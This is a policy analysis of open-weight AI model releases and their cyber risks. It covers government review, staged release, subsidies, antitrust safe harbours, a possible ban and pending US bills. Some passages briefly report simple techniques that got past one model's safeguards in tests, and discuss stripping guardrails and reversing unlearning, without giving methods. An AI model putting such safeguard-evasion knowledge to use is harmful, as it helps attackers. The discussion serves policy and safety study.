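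Fasano and colleagues apply this to GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they grant that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the difference. CAISI, which has no model to sell, separately assessed GLM-5.3 in September and also ranked it as the best open model at hacking.

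Controlling access to a model has drawbacks that a company may be slow to notice because they fall on others. A provider can refuse a legitimate customer, as happened to Hugging Face, or lose the right to serve foreigners overnight, as Anthropic did in June. A single successful theft would also give thieves a model that thousands of defenders were not allowed to have.

Labs that release weights argue partly that openness helps those defenders. Zuckerberg makes the most ambitious version of this argument, that wide access would let everyone repair their systems. AISI worries about open models but also says that some safety research, including its own, requires the weights. Chinese labs have tended to give plainer reasons. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that the company wanted to contribute to research and that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our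 models", according to Uren. The second reason applies while customers are hard to win, so it might not last.

Most companies on either side don't apply one rule to all models. OpenAI and Google publish some models and keep their flagships closed, so they seem to accept that openness is safe enough below some level of capability. Anthropic's policy seems consistent with that view in principle, since its requirements get stricter as capability rises. The argument is mainly about where that level lies in 2026 and who gets to set it.

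### What evidence could settle

In early autumn, Nathan Lambert proposed GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about open models. He wrote that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally leaked Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no disaster.

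A rush of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software and several large hacks followed, in what people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He still thinks harm requires several steps after an attacker finds a flaw, and that open models help balance attack and defence.

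October's events are not yet good evidence for either side. Defenders often find the vulnerabilities that are disclosed, so a rise in disclosures could mean that the software is getting safer. Attackers may also have used closed models, older tools or no AI at all. Investigators would need to know which model was used in each attack to tell whether GLM-5.3 contributed, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that this is hard for a victim to find out.

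This disagreement is factual, at least in principle, as are the questions of how quickly a foreign intelligence service can replace a model it is denied, how many low-skilled attackers a release brings in, and how often closed providers turn away real investigators. Labs and governments could collect much of the missing evidence, for example by recording how long defenders with early access take to deliver fixes, or how many requests from verified investigators a provider blocks. If fixes usually took a year, Anthropic's case for a head start of a few months would be much weaker. Lambert would have to give up much of his case if open models turned up repeatedly in attacks by people with no earlier record of serious hacking.

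People would disagree even with better data, because they weigh the risks and benefits differently. Some would accept more fraud and data theft to keep companies and governments from controlling the best tools, while others would give up many everyday benefits to avoid a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Commey's model takes the social cost of catastrophe as an input, so it can show how much the answer depends on that cost but not what the cost should be.

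Whether withholding a model improves safety also depends on whose safety counts. A government that withholds a model to protect its own power grid may leave hospitals in poorer countries without a good defensive tool, since those hospitals are unlikely to be on an American company's list of trusted partners. An American official and an Indonesian one could therefore agree on every rate in Commey's formulas and still want the lab to do different things.

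## How might government pressure shape the next releases?

Most large labs already publish some models and withhold others, so government pressure will probably affect which models they publish, when, and on what conditions. Labs could keep their open models one tier below the frontier, publish former flagships after a delay, publish only after government tests, or publish in return for legal protection. A government could also restrict or ban open models above some capability level.

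### Weaker models and older ones

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open models a tier below their flagships, and this will probably remain the usual practice. It suits a government that wants American open models to be widely used but doesn't want to give away its lead. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) expected that Washington might encourage open weights up to some capability threshold and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. In August 2026, Senator Jim Banks urged the administration to create incentives for American open models (Reuters, *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate*, 2026). Such incentives would most likely produce more second-tier releases, because those require a lab to give up the least.

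*Position* (2025), a machine-learning paper, proposes requiring frontier labs to publish small "analog" versions of their large models. The paper argues that this would add little cost, since labs can reuse their data and infrastructure, and that safety methods developed on small models also work on frontier ones. Safety researchers would gain most, while a start-up might gain nothing, because a model good enough to study can still be too weak to build a product on. A lab could also evade the requirement by publishing a small model that performs poorly.

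A delayed release avoids this problem, since the model was once the lab's best. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Meta did something similar after a much shorter delay, publishing Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026 when it already had a more capable version, 1.3.

A lab gives up less income if it waits to release a model's weights, because it earns most of its return in the first months. Waiting also makes the release safer. AISI estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so after that time attackers can probably get a similar open model elsewhere. But waiting also makes the model less competitive with Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by an average of four months in general ability. If that holds, an American flagship released after a year would be about eight months behind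 the best open model. Releasing it after four months would roughly match the competition, but the lab would give up much more income.

Even an old American model would help researchers and companies that want a stable one. But a lab that promised to publish each flagship model after a year could delay publication by counting from the day it stops selling the model, since it chooses that day.

### Testing before publication

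The White House could bring about the third form by adding open models to its review, which officials have said they might do. OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss are a partial precedent, though no outside body had to approve the result.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have the most developed proposal. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with government institutes such as AISI setting the thresholds and test methods. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model meets a defined standard. Anyone could download a model that passed. A model that exceeded the safety thresholds but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox,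 which would let them use and study the model without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to open at any level.

They give an example of why all labs would need the same standard. In 2025 Anthropic treated its Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk and kept it closed, while an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on overall benchmarks, was free to download. General benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score implies, but nobody had tested both models the same way.

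The American start-up Thinking Machines has proposed a similar path for its own models. According to SmarterX, the company would start with monitored API access and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates, up to full publication. This approach suits a company that hosts its own model. The checked-download stage in the Brussels proposal is riskier because downloaded models could leak.

Large labs would be best able to handle compulsory tests. A lab could defeat the purpose of the tests by submitting only an ordinary version of its model, so testers would need to retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

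### Avoiding the review by publishing

For now the government reviews only closed models, so a lab can avoid the delay by publishing a model's weights, which it can't undo. The 2025 export rule on weights had the same weakness. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares that rule to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online."

A hypothetical firm, much smaller than OpenAI, has a new model close to the review's threshold. It expects to earn $40 million a month from selling access for the four months before competitors catch up. If it publishes the weights immediately, it expects to earn $110 million from hosting and support. It could also sell access without submitting the model, since the review is voluntary. Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered this risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. The firm estimates a 30% chance that skipping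 the review would lead to an order costing it $200 million, an expected loss of $60 million.

| Choice | Expected profit if the review takes one month | Expected profit if it takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the model, then sell access | $120 million | $80 million |
| Publish the weights | $110 million | $110 million |
| Sell access without a review | $100 million | $100 million |

The firm submits its model if the review takes one month, but publishes it instead if the review takes two. A review can take two months because the executive order's 30-day limit doesn't cover the trusted-partner stage.

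More generally, let $V$ be the profit from selling access immediately, $B$ the profit from publishing immediately, $T$ the number of months before competitors catch up, and $d$ the delay. If the firm had to wait just as long to publish, the delay would shrink both profits in the same proportion, so the firm would publish only if $B > V$. The exemption therefore changes its choice between submitting and publishing when

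$$V\left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right) < B < V$$

In the example, a two-month review changes the choice of any firm that could earn between $80 million and $160 million by publishing.

The firm's profit leaves out most of the damage that a bad release could do. Suppose a dangerous flaw has a 5% chance of appearing after launch. If the firm controls the model, it can fix the flaw in days, and the damage is $100 million. If copies are in circulation, the damage is $1 billion. Publishing then earns the firm $30 million but adds $45 million of expected damage, nearly all of it to other people. Publishing may still benefit society overall, because other people also gain from an open model, but the firm doesn't need to consider the harm or the benefit to others.

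Several things would weaken the incentive to publish. If the firm could finish half of a two-month review while preparing its launch, it would go back to submitting the model. If courts made it pay more than two-thirds of the added damage, publishing would no longer be worth it. Officials could hold the evasion against the firm when its next model was due, or end the exemption. For a leader such as Anthropic, $V$ is so much larger than $B$ that no likely delay would change the decision. There is no public evidence that any lab has published a model to avoid the review.

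Licences with revenue thresholds make the problem slightly worse. If a firm can publish its weights and still charge the largest hosts, as Moonshot does, $B$ rises and the firm still avoids the review. The framework is unpublished, so it isn't clear whether a model under such a licence counts as open. A firm might also qualify as open with terms so narrow that hardly anyone could use the model.

### Paying for safer open models

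Governments could also pay labs to meet a safety standard. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes a ban and wants safer American open models to become a national priority. He argues that the United States is best placed to develop two kinds of protection because it leads in safety research and has most of the world's computing capacity. One removes dangerous biological and hacking abilities from a model before release, and the other adds guardrails that users can't easily strip out. He would share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

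Hedlin also thinks that open American frontier models would make an agreement with China easier. If only China published such models, Beijing could see an American proposal for safety rules as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries published them, the rules would place comparable limits on each.

Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay any American lab that delivers an open model meeting set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the lab. Hedlin thinks the sum has to be in the tens of billions of dollars. The hypothetical lab needed more than $420 million to make a release worthwhile, so $10 billion could pay for more than 20 releases of that size, but a leading lab with a much bigger business would ask for much more. Hedlin also wants agencies to prefer secure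 open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and he suggests that closed labs sell American open labs the right to distil their models.

The technical part is the hardest. Özcan and colleagues describe training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but they consider both early-stage. Researchers don't know whether an attacker could restore what a developer had erased. Because the government would pay only on delivery, it would spend nothing if no lab met the standard. The standard would have to require testing the safeguards against attempts to retrain the model, because otherwise labs could be paid for safeguards that fail soon after release.

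### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a safe harbour for AI labs in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. It would protect labs from antitrust liability when they cooperate with rivals on safety, theft and distillation. To qualify, a lab would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

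Lawfare explains that the law at issue is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. A company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused. Just Security reports that labs have complained about this risk for years, and that some of their employees privately blame cautious company lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The proposed safe harbour covers only antitrust, so it would not protect a developer from claims by the victims of an attack that its published model helped someone carry out.

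The proposal responds to the complaint that American labs release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. A schedule would give them a reason to choose an American model. The Manhattan Institute also expects regular releases to lower prices, because many hosts would compete to run the same weights. Hosts and start-ups would gain most from that. The leading labs would gain a legal right to cooperate, which they might value if they are losing a lot to distillation.

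It's doubtful that labs would value an antitrust safe harbour enough to accept the Manhattan Institute's conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without one, so present law does not prevent all cooperation, though they may have avoided unreleased models for legal reasons. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced on 23 July, that would settle how antitrust law applies when labs share information about frontier risks. The bill's stated purpose includes no duty to publish anything. If Congress passes a bill like that without conditions, labs will get the protection anyway and have no reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's version.

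The independent evaluation also gives a lab that would rather not publish a reason to want its model to fail the safety test, since it could then withhold the weights without losing its antitrust protection. To counter this, Congress could require a lab whose model fails to offer a safer replacement within a few months, and suspend its protection if it doesn't.

### What a ban would require

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The United States has never had such a ban. The closest precedent is China's draft export list, which would require a lab to get a licence before publishing its largest models, though officials plan to grant one automatically. A serious attack traced to an open model would probably do more than any lobbying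 to bring about an American equivalent.

A ban could work fairly well against American developers before they publish, because they are few, operate openly, and have large businesses to lose. It could also reach American hosts, as MacCarthy points out, but it would do little about people who already had a copy.

Officials would also have to decide which models are dangerous enough to ban. A limit on the number of operations used in training is easy to check, but a developer can stop just below it or distil a smaller model from a larger one. A limit on capability is closer to the risk, but test results depend on how hard the testers try. A lab could also publish a model that stays below the limit, along with instructions for training it further.

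An American developer could challenge a ban as a restriction on speech. Lawfare recounts that in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody writes them or reads them for ideas. Even if weights were protected, the government could defend a ban as a legitimate rule that affects speech only incidentally. Another appeals court used that reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) to uphold an order against distributing code for unlocking DVDs, though it accepted that the amendment covered the code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. For licences that affect speech, courts have generally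 wanted quick decisions and prompt judicial review.

The effect on other countries would depend on whose models the ban covered. If it stopped only American releases, governments that want to run their own AI would use Chinese models instead. If it also stopped American companies from hosting Chinese models, a foreign government that rents computers from Amazon might have to move to another supplier.

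Some critics distrust the safety case for restricting open models because closed labs would gain customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

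In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a Wilson Center commentary, Frank argues against a ban because the main obstacles to building a biological weapon are laboratory access, materials and practical skill. He wants Congress to strengthen controls on those instead. This is a good argument about weapons that need a laboratory, but it doesn't apply to hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer. Frank also writes that nearly the whole industry outside Anthropic doesn't believe in the supposed risks, but the companies behind Microsoft's July letter conceded that open weights carry real risks.

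### Bills and state laws

As of December 2026, no federal statute restricts publishing a model's weights on the basis of its capability. The bills in Congress would move policy in different directions, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act supports open models most directly. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans says the bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the use of American open models and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. The bill counts a model as American if US persons developed it and made it available. Neither measure would pay labs to publish models, or change what they may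 publish.

The FRONTIER Act is broader. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. The bill covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

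The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors, lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A lab that had assessed a model for sale through an API would therefore have to assess it again before releasing the weights. This is nearly the opposite of the White House exemption. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce official would set the criteria for such modifications within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

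The compute threshold may leave out the models at issue. Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model, was probably below it. By the same rough calculation as for the EU's threshold, the model would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach this threshold, which is implausibly many. The June draft also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, but that would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

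The AI Kill Switch Act could restrict open models without mentioning them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) adds that the government could order a shutdown or restrictions. Developers can't slow, suspend or shut down copies that others have downloaded, so the bill would amount to a ban on releasing the weights of any model it covers, unless it makes an exception.

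Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, says it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models, and allow companies to appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so the bill's effect on open models was unknown.

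That would matter because the main state laws don't include the White House's exemption. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to large developers of frontier models whether or not they publish the weights. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, drew what Just Security describes as an intense backlash for including open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The newer laws mainly require disclosure and incident reports, which an open developer can provide about as easily as a closed one.

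### Signs to watch

Labs and officials will often describe their intentions misleadingly or not at all, so the best signs of what they intend are actions that require them to give something up or that outsiders can check.

| Form of release | What would suggest it is emerging |
|---|---|
| One tier below the frontier | OpenAI and Google keep publishing new open models, each clearly weaker than the flagship of the day |
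| Older flagships after a delay | A lab names the publication date when it launches the closed model, and keeps to it |
| After government testing | The developer of an open model reports government tests that finished before publication |
| Under a safe harbour | A congressional committee adds a release schedule to an antitrust bill |
| Restriction or ban | A lab cancels an announced release after a government order, or Hugging Face blocks a model in the United States |

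Without a government order, a cancelled release would be weak evidence of government pressure, because labs also change their plans for commercial and technical reasons. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice but still published it.

The exemption's effect would be easiest to see in companies just behind the leaders. Avoiding a delay would be a plausible motive if a company that had kept its earlier models closed released the weights of a new one soon after the review had delayed a competitor, and the new model was good enough at hacking that a closed release would have needed review. That explanation would be more convincing if the company went back to closed releases once officials shortened the review or extended it to open models.
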